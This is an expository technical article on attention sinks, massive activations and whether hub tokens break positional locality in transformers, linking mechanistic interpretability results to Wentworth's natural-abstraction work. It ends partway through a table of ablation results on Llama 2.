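# Attention sinks, massive activations and register tokens: do hub tokens break locality by position in transformers?

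## How information moves between positions in a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, such as the words of a text or the pieces of an image, by repeatedly updating its description of each item with information from the whole sequence. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and almost every large language model now uses a version of it. The step that mixes information between items is called attention. It works across any distance, so the description of the last word on a page can take in information from the first word as directly as from the word next to it.

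Trained transformers direct much of their attention to a few positions, called attention sinks, often the first token of a text. If these positions connect all the others, the number of tokens between two words may be a poor guide to how much one depends on the other. Whether this is true depends on what information attention moves between positions, and how much.

### Tokens, patches and the residual stream

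Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2 7B, an open-weight language model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens; Llama 3 8B has 128,256. The model looks up each token in a table and gets a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. The original transformer used $d = 512$, and current models use thousands. A token's position is its place in the text. The same token can occur at two positions, and it starts from the same vector at both.

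A transformer needs only a small change to handle images. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into square patches of $P \times P$ pixels, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches, and turns each patch into a vector with a learned linear map. With 16-pixel patches, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 positions. The patches enter the network in raster order, row by row (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026). Vertically adjacent patches are therefore 14 places apart in the sequence, which is a good reason to measure distance between patches on the grid.

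This network, the vision transformer, also has one extra vector in front of the patches, the class token. It starts with no image content, and its final state serves as the summary from which the model classifies the image. (The textbook gives "register token" as a second name for it. Other vision researchers use that name for extra tokens whose outputs the model discards.)

From the first layer to the last, the model keeps one running vector for each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. Each layer consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the stream:

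$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + F(\text{normalized stream})_i$$

Each block adds to the vector at position $i$ rather than overwriting it, so at any depth that vector equals the starting vector plus everything earlier blocks have added. A contribution stays in the sum unless a later block adds its negative.

Models in the Llama family apply a normalization step called RMSNorm before each block. RMSNorm, introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019), divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2}$, so every position's vector enters the block at the same length, up to a learned rescaling. Multiplying a whole vector by a thousand therefore makes no difference to the block, but a few enormous entries shrink all the others towards zero.

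Normalization and the feed-forward block each act on one position at a time, so attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the feed-forward block when describing the Llama design, which also shaped later open models such as Qwen and Mistral.

### One attention head

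An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel, eight of them in the original transformer. Each head has its own learned matrices and computes three vectors from the normalized stream $\tilde{x}_i$ at every position, a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q \tilde{x}_i, \qquad k_i = W_K \tilde{x}_i, \qquad v_i = W_V \tilde{x}_i$$

To update position $i$, the head compares $i$'s query with the key at each position $j$ by taking their dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by the square root of the head's dimension keeps these scores in a workable range. A softmax then converts the scores into attention weights:

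$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The head's output at position $i$ is the weighted sum of the values:

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

One more matrix, $W_O$, maps $o_i$ back to the width of the stream, and the model adds the result to the stream at position $i$. The heads in a layer do not interact. Elhage and colleagues show that concatenating the heads' outputs and multiplying by one large matrix, as the process is usually described, is equivalent to calculating each head's contribution separately and adding them up.

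When position $i$ attends to position $j$, information moves from $j$ to $i$. A position that receives a lot of attention can therefore send information to many others, but that attention alone is not evidence that the position has received any information itself.

The softmax also makes the weights $A_{ij}$ for a given $i$ sum to one, so more weight on one position leaves less for the others. A head that detects nothing relevant to $i$ must still distribute the full weight. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) reports that the researchers who first described attention sinks attributed them to this constraint. Because exponentials are never zero, every position that $i$ can attend to gets some weight, even if it is only a millionth. With 1,000 such positions, the average weight is 0.001.

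The value $v_j$ does not depend on $i$, so within one head, every position that attends to $j$ receives the same vector, scaled by that position's attention weight on $j$. Elhage and colleagues make the more general point that where a head moves information from is separable from what it moves. Queries and keys determine the source, while values and $W_O$ determine what the head moves.

### Weights without values

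Because $o_i$ is a sum of products, the contribution of $j$ to $i$ is $A_{ij} v_j$, and a large weight on a tiny value can amount to very little. Take three tokens, and let the third gather information from all three through a head whose values have only two entries:

| Source $j$ | Weight $A_{3j}$ | Value $v_j$ | Contribution $A_{3j}v_j$ | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | (0.03, −0.04) | (0.027, −0.036) | 0.045 |
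| 2 | 0.1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.100 |
| 3 | about 0 | (0.8, −0.6) | about (0, 0) | about 0 |

The output is (0.087, 0.044). Token 2 contributes more than twice as much to it as token 1, even though token 1 has nine times the attention weight, so a map of attention weights would wrongly show token 1 as the main source. The two would contribute equally if token 1's value were a ninth as long as token 2's, but in the table it is a twentieth as long.

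Hardly any of token 1's content reaches token 3, but its key still controls how much of token 2's content does. Removing token 1 raises the weight on token 2 from 0.1 to nearly 1, so the output becomes roughly (0.6, 0.8), ten times as long as before. "The effect of $j$ on $i$" can therefore mean either how much of $j$'s content reaches $i$ or how much $j$ changes what $i$ receives from other tokens, and one can be small when the other is large.

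*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) checked how often the pattern in the table occurs in BERT, an early Google language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. For 992 Wikipedia passages, it recorded each attention weight and the length of the vector that the weight multiplies (the value after $W_O$). In the head with the widest spread, those lengths ran from 0.96 to 12.66, so a weight of 0.1 on the longest vector could contribute more than a weight of 1 on the shortest. Averaged over heads, however, the standard deviation of the lengths was only 22% of their mean, so for most tokens the weight is a tolerable approximation of the contribution.

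Attention weights are most misleading for the tokens that attract the most attention, which look like hubs on an attention map. BERT's input format marks the end of each passage with a separator token, which gets very large weights, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that it contributes little. The rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of the vector it multiplies was −0.69 for separators, against −0.06 for ordinary words. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) describes a similar mismatch in OpenAI's language model GPT-2, where tokens with low attention can have much longer value vectors. The length of a token's weighted contribution is a clear improvement on the weight alone, but it is still a rough measure, since two long contributions that point in opposite directions cancel in the sum.

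### Masks and positional encodings

Some models restrict which positions may attend to which. They add a mask to the scores before the softmax. The mask is a table of numbers, with zero where attention is allowed and minus infinity where it is not. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, a forbidden position gets a weight of exactly zero.

In a causal model, position $i$ can attend only to itself and earlier positions. GPT-2, Llama and most current language models are causal because they learn by predicting each next token and could otherwise copy that token from the input. In a bidirectional model, such as BERT or the vision transformer, every position can attend to every other. The translation model of Vaswani and colleagues used bidirectional attention in the half that processed the source sentence and causal attention in the half that produced the translation.

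The causal mask lets information move only from earlier positions to later ones. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is 1 in every head and layer, whatever text follows. It can send information to every later position but receives none from them, while the last token can receive information from every earlier position but can't send any to them. Bidirectional models don't have this built-in asymmetry.

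Nothing in the attention formula so far refers to order. Without a mask, shuffling the input tokens would simply shuffle the outputs in the same way. (A causal mask breaks this symmetry by itself, since the third position has three tokens to draw on and the tenth has ten.) Models therefore include positional encodings, which make the scores depend on where tokens are as well as on what they are. Vaswani and colleagues added a fixed pattern of waves to each token's starting vector, with entries

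$$PE_{p,\,2m} = \sin\!\left(\frac{p}{10000^{2m/d}}\right), \qquad PE_{p,\,2m+1} = \cos\!\left(\frac{p}{10000^{2m/d}}\right)$$

for position $p$. The wavelengths run from about 6 tokens to about 63,000. They chose this pattern because the encoding at position $p + k$ is a linear function of the encoding at $p$ for any fixed offset $k$, which they hoped would make it easy to learn to attend by relative position. Llama uses rotary encodings instead: it rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the position, so that the encoding enters each score only through the offset between the two tokens. The values are left alone.

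The vision transformer learns one vector per position. These vectors initially carry no information about the grid of patches, so the network has to learn the spatial relations between patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues saw no significant gain from encodings with the two dimensions built in. They contrast the model's global attention layers with the layers of convolutional networks, which combine only neighbouring pixels or features.

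None of these encodings prevents a large attention weight on a distant position. If nearby tokens do affect each other more in a trained transformer, that is mostly learned.

### The transformer as a layered graph

The possible paths of information form a graph with a node for every position at every layer. An edge runs from position $j$ at one layer to position $i$ at the next if $i$ may attend to $j$. Each position also has an edge to itself at the next layer, because the residual stream carries its vector forward regardless of attention. Information can travel only along these edges, one layer at a time.

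Li and Guo (2026), in *Hasse Diagrams for Attention*, give the formal version. Let $G$ be a table with $G_{ji} = 1$ where there is an edge from $j$ to $i$ and 0 elsewhere. If every layer has the same mask, the table of which inputs can reach which outputs after $L$ layers is

$$R^{(L)} = G^L$$

where the multiplication uses "and" and "or" in place of times and plus. Extra layers can add connections to $R$ but never remove them, because of the edges from each position to itself.

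Suppose a restricted mask lets each position attend only to itself and the four tokens before it. After one layer, position 1,001 holds information from as far back as position 997. After two layers, it holds information from position 993, because position 997 drew on 993 in the first layer. Reaching position 1 takes 250 layers. GPT-3 has 96, so under this mask nothing at position 1 could affect position 1,001. Vaswani and colleagues worked out that, in general, the number of layers needed grows as $n/r$ for a text of $n$ tokens and a neighbourhood of size $r$. Full attention needs only one layer for a text of any length.

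The hop distance between two nodes of a graph is the smallest number of links on a path between them. In a bidirectional model with full attention, it is one for every pair of positions, as Lee points out. In a causal model, it is one from any token to any later token, and there is no path from a later token to an earlier one. Counting permitted links would not distinguish a neighbour from a token a thousand places away even if no position attracted more attention than any other. Any useful measure of distance has to depend on how much information each link carries.

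For a single edge, that is the product $A_{ij} v_j$ again. For a longer route the weights multiply. Elhage and colleagues analyse small transformers by expanding the calculation into a sum over paths, and the same expansion gives the size of a two-step route. If position $k$ takes in information from $j$ in one layer and $i$ takes in information from $k$ in the next, the part of $x_j$ that arrives at $i$ by way of $k$ carries the factor

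$$A^{(2)}_{ik}\, A^{(1)}_{kj}$$

along with the value and output matrices of the two heads (leaving aside normalization and the feed-forward blocks). Both weights have to be substantial. If $i$ gives $k$ a weight of 0.9 but $k$ had spread its own attention evenly over 1,000 positions, the factor is 0.0009, slightly less than $i$ would get from $j$ directly by spreading its attention evenly too. The order of the layers matters as well: if $i$ draws on $k$ only in layer 5, and $k$ first draws on $j$ in layer 6, nothing from $j$ reaches $i$ by that route.

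## Positional distance and the argument that hubs defeat it

The number of tokens between two positions is useful as a distance only if positions that are far apart depend little on each other. One line of AI alignment research needs such a distance. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, is looking for a mathematical account of abstraction, the process by which a person thinks of a water bottle as an object with a position and a lid and ignores its molecules. His account depends on what matters "far away", so anyone who applies it to the inside of a transformer first has to decide which positions are far apart.

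### Wentworth's "far away"

Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a set of slides on the theory, describes an abstraction of some chunk of the world $X$ as a summary of the information in $X$ that is relevant far from it. As a formula, a summary $f(X)$ is good enough if

$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X)) \quad \text{for every } Y \text{ far away from } X$$

For example, you can predict how a box of gas affects things outside it about as well from its pressure, volume and temperature as from the positions of all its molecules. The formal version takes as given a set $Z_i$ of "nearby" variables for each variable $X_i$, and doesn't specify how to choose these sets.

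For physical objects the choice is fairly easy, because influences have to travel through space. In the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, host Daniel Filan asks what counts as far away, and Wentworth answers with Markov blankets. He treats the world as a causal graph. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates one side of the graph from the other, so that once the blanket's values are known, the inside holds no further information about the outside. A sphere around an object (in space and time) is a blanket, since no influence can get out without crossing it. Given a series of nested spheres, "far away" means beyond many of them. Filan objects that the spheres could be packed closely or loosely, so they can't distinguish three units of distance from ten, and Wentworth agrees.

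His main result about such nested blankets is the Telephone Theorem, which he named after the game in which people whisper a message down a line. Call the original message $M_0$ and the successive blankets $M_1, M_2, \dots$ Each blanket can hold only what the one before it passed on, so the information about $M_0$ never increases:

$$I(M_0; M_{n+1}) \le I(M_0; M_n)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. A quantity that never rises and can't drop below zero must level off, and from then on each blanket passes on practically everything it has about $M_0$. In the limit,

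$$P(M_0 \mid M_n) = P(M_0 \mid M_{n+1})$$

A feature that degrades a little at every step eventually disappears, while one that is copied exactly arrives intact. If each person in the line flips a yes-or-no message by mistake 1% of the time, its correlation with the original after $n$ people is $0.98^n$, which is 0.13 after 100 people and 0.00004 after 500.

As published criticism points out, the theorem does not show that a few numbers capture everything relevant far away, although Wentworth has cited it as a reason to expect such low-dimensional summaries. A chain in which every blanket copies the whole of $M_0$ satisfies the theorem, and no information about $M_0$ is lost. The theorem also describes a limit of infinitely many blankets, while a text has a finite number of tokens.

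### When a block of tokens is a blanket

In a text, the obvious counterpart to a sphere is a block of adjacent tokens. Whether the block screens anything depends on the links around it. Under the restricted mask, each position attends only to itself and the four tokens before it, so no link spans more than four places. Information from position 500 or earlier can therefore reach position 505 or later only through positions 501 to 504, which makes the vectors at those four positions, taken across every layer, a blanket.

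Now let position 900 attend directly to position 1 in a single layer. Information from position 1 can reach position 900 without touching the block, which therefore no longer screens one side from the other. Widening it doesn't help: even the block from 2 to 899 leaves the direct link in place. A set of positions is a blanket in this sense only if every path from one side to the other runs through it, and one bypass is enough to spoil that. (If all the bypasses ran through one hub, the block plus the hub would screen again, which is why some measures of distance condition on hubs.)

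Under full attention, every permitted pair of tokens has such a bypass in every layer, so strictly speaking no block of adjacent tokens is a blanket. Wentworth proved his theorem for worlds with local dynamics, and in the interview he says our world qualifies because of the speed of light. A transformer with full attention has no comparable limit, because information can cross the whole text in one layer.

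A transformer also has blankets of other shapes. All the vectors at one layer form a blanket, since later layers compute from nothing else, but a series of these blankets measures depth in the network rather than distance along the text. In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) identify the blanket between earlier and later tokens as the "history state", the smallest set of stored values that, together with the current token, fixes the model's predictions for the rest of the text. In a transformer, the history state consists of the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so it grows with the text. A recurrent model reads one token at a time and keeps only a state of fixed size, which it rewrites at each step, so information from earlier tokens must pass through every intermediate state, as in a game of Telephone.

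### The argument in five premises

Someone might grant all this and still use positional distance, on the grounds that most of the bypasses carry next to nothing. Hubs are a threat to that reply. No author appears to have made the argument in full. Its parts come from separate work on abstraction, attention sinks and small-world graphs, and joining them takes five premises:

1. Leaving hubs aside, the dependence between two positions falls towards zero as their positional distance grows. Otherwise there is no positional locality for hubs to break.
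2. Trained transformers contain hubs, positions that exchange attention with a large share of all the others.
3. The hubs have links in both directions, taking in information from many positions and sending information to many. A position that only sends can't connect two others.
4. What the hubs send is specific to the input. If a hub sends out the same vector whatever the text, receiving it reveals nothing about any other token.
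5. The dependence that hubs add is large, and no reasonable change in the measure of distance removes it.

The conclusion is that positional distance does not define "far away" in a transformer.

Premise 1 looks like the safest of the five, but connectivity can't make it true, because full attention joins every permitted pair of tokens in one hop. Any decay with distance has to come from the attention weights and from what the model has learned about text, so the statistics of text are the place to start.

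### Decay with distance in text

*Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (2016) measured how the mutual information between two symbols depends on the number of symbols between them. It fell roughly as a power law, $d^{-\alpha}$ for distance $d$, in English and French text, the human genome and the music of Bach. A power law falls much more slowly than the exponential decay of a message in the game of Telephone. But most of the long-range information seemed to come from poems in the French sample and from html-like markup in the Wikipedia sample.

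*Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) disputed the result for ordinary prose, where it found that the information decayed exponentially and was almost flat after about ten characters. According to the paper, language does have long-range correlations, but this measure probably doesn't capture them. *Mutual Information Scaling and Expressive Power of Sequence Models* (2019) later found both patterns in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The information decayed exponentially up to about 10 characters, then followed a power law with an exponent of 0.3 from about 50 to 1,000 characters, halving with every tenfold increase in distance.

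Counting tokens may be the wrong way to measure distance in language, since grammar links words that stand far apart. *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (2025) measured the dependence between parts of speech both along the sentence and along the branches of its syntax tree. A power law fitted better than an exponential in both cases, so measuring distance along the tree did not produce a sharp cutoff either.

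All of these results concern pairs of tokens, and Chen and colleagues show that pairwise results can be badly misleading. In a language where every token of a text is a copy of the first, which is drawn at random from a vocabulary of $M$ tokens, any two tokens share $\log M$ bits (15 bits for the 32,000 tokens of Llama 2), however far apart they are. Yet each token depends only on its immediate neighbour, so a single token is a perfect blanket, screening everything before it from everything after it. Screening therefore does not require shared information to decay with distance.

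Many distant tokens can jointly matter a good deal even when each matters very little. In real text, the information between two single tokens decays with distance, as Chen and colleagues confirmed on old books and Wikipedia, while the information between two adjacent blocks grows as a power of their length. This growth is also a reason to doubt that low-dimensional summaries are enough, at least across a boundary between adjacent blocks, because no summary of fixed size could hold what the first half of a text reveals about the second as the text gets longer.

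### Measuring decay with current models

A language model's probability for the next token can be used to measure how much the whole preceding context helps prediction. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) gave four open-weight models between a few dozen and a few hundred thousand bytes of context and measured how well they predicted the next 32 tokens. They used 500 documents each from collections of historical books and scientific papers. Doubling the context improved prediction at every length they tried, but the improvement from each doubling shrank as a power law with an exponent between 0.27 and 0.38.

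With an exponent of 0.3, doubling a context of 100,000 bytes helps about a quarter as much as doubling a context of 1,000. The larger doubling adds a hundred times as many bytes, so each added byte helps about 1/400 as much. Whether that supports premise 1 depends on whether one measures the gain per doubling or per byte. For computer code, unlike prose, the gain from doubling stayed flat up to about 1,000 bytes before it began to fall.

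Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, isolated the effect of word order. He revealed up to 1,024 tokens of context before a 30-token target, measured how much the target's perplexity (a measure of the model's surprise) dropped, and subtracted the drop that the same words produced in scrambled order. In ten corpora from six language families, the remaining effect per token fell roughly as $1/d$, with a mean exponent of 1.04. Under an exact $1/d$ law the total effect between distances $a$ and $b$ is

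$$\int_a^b \frac{1}{x}\, dx = \ln\frac{b}{a}$$

so the tokens from 10 to 100 places back matter as much in total as those from 100 to 1,000 places back. The balance is approximate. When Barenholtz measured the effect in log-probability, the exponent rose to 1.18, which gives the farther band about two-thirds of the nearer band's total.

He also removed earlier sentences one at a time. About 90% of the nearest sentences helped the prediction, and so did 55–60% of those more than 500 tokens back. After he accounted for distance, a sentence's place in the document made hardly any difference, except that the opening sentences of fiction helped slightly more. The meaning of a text therefore doesn't seem to depend on a few anchor positions. This isn't evidence against hubs inside the model, because deleting the first sentence makes another token the first one.

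These experiments use models to study text. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, measured dependence in the models themselves. Their theorem about when two models respond to the same tokens explicitly assumes premise 1. To check that premise, they took the gradient of each prediction with respect to every earlier token's input vector, which shows how much a small change in that vector would alter the prediction. On texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the dependence fell with distance as a power law with an exponent of about one half to two thirds. Between a fifth and a third of it was on tokens more than 512 positions back, and it fell more slowly in larger models.

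The exponents are easier to compare when they all refer to a single token, character or byte:

| What falls with distance | Material | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Information between two characters (*Mutual Information Scaling and Expressive Power of Sequence Models*) | Wikipedia articles, 50 to 1,000 characters | 0.3 |
| Sensitivity of a prediction to one earlier token (Maiorca and colleagues) | Texts of up to 2,048 tokens | 0.5 to 0.67 |
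| Effect of word order, per token (Barenholtz) | Ten corpora, 10 to about 1,000 tokens | 1.04 |
| Gain from extra context, per byte (one plus the exponent of Lufkin and colleagues) | Books and scientific papers | 1.27 to 1.38 |

Every exponent is positive, so the average dependence between two positions falls towards zero with distance, as premise 1 requires. The implication for locality changes at an exponent of 1. If a text has 10,000 tokens before the current one and the exponent is 1.3, the nearest 100 tokens account for about 83% of the total dependence. With an exponent of 0.5, they account for about 9%, and their share keeps shrinking as the text grows.

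Some of the disagreement may come from measuring different quantities. For weakly correlated variables, mutual information is proportional to the square of the correlation, so if the correlation falls as $d^{-1/2}$, the information falls as $d^{-1}$. Doubling the exponents of Maiorca and colleagues gives 1 to 1.33, close to the two rows below theirs. However, a gradient is not a correlation, and the match could be a coincidence.

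Premise 1 concerns dependence without the contribution of hubs, but measurements on ordinary transformers include that contribution. The best available check comes from Maiorca and colleagues, who also measured recurrent models from the Mamba and RWKV families. These models have no attention, and hence no attention sinks, but their dependence decayed in the same way. Slow decay evidently doesn't need hubs, and its most likely source is the text that all these models learned to predict. The evidence is weaker for models with bidirectional attention. *Why mask diffusion does not work* (2025), on language models that fill in masked tokens, describes a general tendency for predictions to become vaguer farther from the tokens already filled in, because dependence on those tokens weakens with distance.

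An average can also hide how easy most predictions are. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, looked for the shortest stretch of recent text from which a model would still predict the actual next token, with a clear lead over the second most likely token. In texts of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough in 75–80% of cases. They kept only cases that the model got right with confidence, which probably favours easy ones. When they looked instead for the shortest stretch that reproduced the model's whole set of probabilities, the lengths were spread more evenly. Under the strictest threshold, many cases needed either very little context or nearly all of it, mainly in the shorter texts.

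### Windows, and heads that search by content

A designer can impose locality with sliding-window layers, which work like the restricted mask above but with a wider window. Information from beyond the window has to arrive in several steps. But a single full-attention layer anywhere in the stack directly links every permitted pair of positions again, and the global tokens in designs such as BigBird connect any two positions in two steps.

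Many current models mix layer types. In Qwen3.5-9B, one of the four models that Lufkin and colleagues used, 24 of the 32 layers carry information about earlier text in a recurrent state, and the other eight use full attention. Llama 3.1 8B uses full attention in every layer. The gain from doubling the context shrank at almost the same rate in both models, with exponents of 0.27 and 0.29 for books, so changing three-quarters of the layers made little difference to how useful distant text was.

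A head in a full-attention layer can ignore distance altogether, and some nearly do. Elhage and colleagues describe a simple case in small transformers, the induction head. Suppose a contract mentions "Veltman Holdings" on its first page, and the model has just processed "Veltman" on page nine. (Treat each word as one token.) In an early layer, a head that attends to the previous token has already added information to the vector at "Holdings" on page one, recording that the token before it was "Veltman". In a later layer, the query at the new "Veltman" matches the key at that position, and the induction head copies "Holdings" into the prediction. The match depends on what the tokens are, and it works about as well across nine pages as across nine words.

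In large models, a minority of heads appear to do most of the retrieval from long contexts. Maiorca and colleagues cite earlier findings to this effect, and their own experiments are consistent with them. They deleted seven-eighths of the stored keys and values in the language model Qwen3-8B and divided the remaining space among heads according to how much each had needed when the model repeated 200 other documents. The model scored 91.8 on a set of long-context tasks, compared with 95.4 with nothing deleted. When they divided the same space separately within each layer, the score dropped to 72.8.

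A retrieval head breaks positional locality without any hub. It connects two particular positions, and for the next token it may draw on a different position. A transformer without attention sinks would therefore still contain strongly dependent pairs of positions thousands of tokens apart. Premise 1 holds on average but not for every pair, so positional distance cannot strictly define "far away". Hubs might still raise the dependence between ordinary distant pairs, which have no repeated name to match. To count as large in the sense of premise 5, that increase has to stand out in models where a fifth to a third of the dependence already comes from more than 512 tokens back.

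## Attention sinks and massive activations in language models

Premise 2 is that trained transformers contain hubs. The first clear evidence in language models came from an attempt to save memory. As a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new one, so this cache grows with the text. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, wanted to cap the cache so that a chatbot could run all day. The simplest way is to keep only the keys and values of the most recent tokens, which should do little harm if distant tokens don't matter much.

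Predictions collapsed as soon as the opening tokens dropped out of the cache. With a cache of only the latest 1,024 tokens, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a book of 65,000 tokens, which is roughly equivalent to choosing each next token from 5,158 equally likely ones. When Xiao and colleagues kept the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020, the perplexity was 5.40.

They then put line breaks in place of the four opening tokens, and the perplexity was still only 5.60. The model needed something at the start of the text, but it made hardly any difference what. The first four tokens mattered almost entirely by changing how much later tokens received from all the others. (The distance involved is smaller than it looks. The method renumbers positions within the cache, so even at the end of the book the positional encodings placed the opening tokens only about a thousand places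 back.)

Attention maps of Llama 2 7B, averaged over 256 short sentences, showed the source of the dependence. Tokens attended mostly to their neighbours in the first two layers, but in the later layers nearly every head attended heavily to the first token. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks. They attributed the sinks to the softmax, which requires attention weights to sum to one even when a head doesn't need all of that weight. They argued that the excess naturally goes to the opening tokens because almost every later token can attend to them.

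Models differ in how much they depend on attention sinks. With 2,048 recent tokens and no opening ones in the cache, Falcon 7B had a perplexity of 17.9 and MPT 7B had a perplexity of 460. Keeping one opening token in the cache lowered Falcon 7B's perplexity to 12.1 and MPT 7B's to 15.

### How to measure a sink

The strictest definition deals with one head at a time. Position $s$ is a sink for a set of positions $Q$ if

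$$A_{is} \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } Q$$

where $\varepsilon$ is small, say 0.1. All the other tokens together then get at most $\varepsilon$ of $i$'s attention in that head. For such a sink to be a hub, $Q$ has to include a large share of the positions that can attend to $s$.

A model has hundreds of heads, so a looser measure based on averages is more practical. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, take the average weight that position $k$ receives in head $h$ of layer $l$ from itself and all later positions in a text of $T$ tokens:

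$$\alpha_k^{l,h} = \frac{1}{T-k+1} \sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{ik}^{l,h}$$

They count the head as having a sink at $k$ if this average exceeds a threshold, which they set to 0.3. The sink ratio is the share of the model's heads that have a sink at $k$. They kept $T$ at 64 because the ratio tends to fall as texts get longer.

If every position spread its attention evenly over the positions available to it, the first token would receive an average weight of $\frac{1}{64}\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{64}\right) = 0.074$. To pass the threshold of 0.3, it must receive at least four times as much. Because no weight can exceed 1, an average above 0.3 also requires at least 22% of the positions to give the first token a weight of 0.1 or more, which rules out heads where only two or three positions attend to it.

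Most heads in large models do pass. These are the sink ratios that Gu and colleagues measured at the first token:

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

The chat versions of these models had similar ratios, and even a Pythia model with 14 million parameters had sinks. Premise 2 therefore holds for text, though a sink at the first token of a causal model can send information to later positions but cannot receive any from them.

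Positional encoding explains the odd results in the last column of the table. When every token is the same, each position in the models with rotary encodings averages identical values, so it gets the same result whatever its attention weights. All 64 positions then have the same internal vector, and the attention that the first token usually collects is spread over all of them. GPT-2 adds a different positional vector to each token, so its first token remains distinct. In Llama and Mistral, the first token is evidently a sink because of its internal vector, which other positions can also have.

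*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes another criterion, based on the total attention a token receives in a head. A token is a sink if its total exceeds the average by a large factor, which earlier work set at 1,000. Each position gives out a total weight of one, so the average total is one and a sink has to receive more than 1,000, which is impossible in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer. In a text of 4,096 tokens, a sink needs an average weight of about 0.24, close to the threshold that Gu and colleagues use, but in a text of a million tokens an average of about 0.001 is enough.

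Su and colleagues also require that a sink carry little information, which would settle much of premise 4 by definition. If "sink" means only a position that receives a disproportionate share of attention, it remains an open question whether that position sends anything specific to the text.

### Where sinks sit

The attention sink is usually the first token, but some models have more sinks. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, located extreme internal values in a range of models and found that attention concentrates on the tokens that have them. In Llama 2 13B, GPT-2 and MPT, only the first token has these values. In Llama 2 7B, the first period or line break in the text has them too. In a larger group of models, which includes Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B, they also occur at other punctuation marks, at words with little meaning of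 their own, such as "and", "from" and "of", and at the numeral "2" in certain contexts such as dates.

Punctuation marks and function words could be more useful hubs than the first token because they can take in information from the tokens before them. In Mixtral 8x7B, however, most of those that act as hubs occur early in the text, even when the input is 4,096 tokens long, so they have relatively little to take in.

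Changing the training data can move a sink. Gu and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, in which the first token was a sink in 18% of heads. When they replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, the sink moved to the second token (14% of heads, against 2% for the first). When they always put the same token in second or third place, the sink moved there. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with a special learned token at the start of every text. Afterwards, the model needed only that one initial token in the cache, while an otherwise identical model still benefited from keeping more than one.

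In sliding-window layers, Gu and colleagues found a sink on the first token of the text for as long as the window included it. Once the window had moved past that token, the oldest token in the window did not become a sink in its place. They saw much the same in Mistral 7B, and in their own models a small enough window prevented sinks from forming at all. A model with only sliding-window layers would therefore lose its hub after the first window of text.

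They also tested the softmax explanation. In a one-billion-parameter model, they replaced the softmax with a function that scores each token separately, so the weights no longer had to sum to one. The sink ratio dropped from 45% to 2.5%, and the model predicted text almost as well. In a smaller model, they used the same function but rescaled the weights to sum to one, and the sinks came back. The sum-to-one constraint seems to be a large part of why sinks exist, but it doesn't explain how a model gets one particular token to draw so much attention.

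### Massive activations

The extreme values that Sun, Chen and colleagues found are called massive activations. An activation here is the value of one channel in one token's residual stream vector. It is massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the four largest values at a middle layer were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. No other value among roughly 40,000 came close. Llama 2 70B had values above 15,000.

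Massive activations occur in the same few channels whatever the text. In Llama 2 7B, these are channels 1415 and 2533 out of 4,096. The activations appear abruptly in the output of layer 2, stay almost constant through the middle of the network and disappear in the last few layers.

To find out what the values do, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed them at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run as usual. They set the values to zero in one version and to their average over 100 other texts in another.

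| Llama 2 model | Change to the massive activations | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| 7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| 7B | Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| 13B | None | 4.88 | 71.94% |
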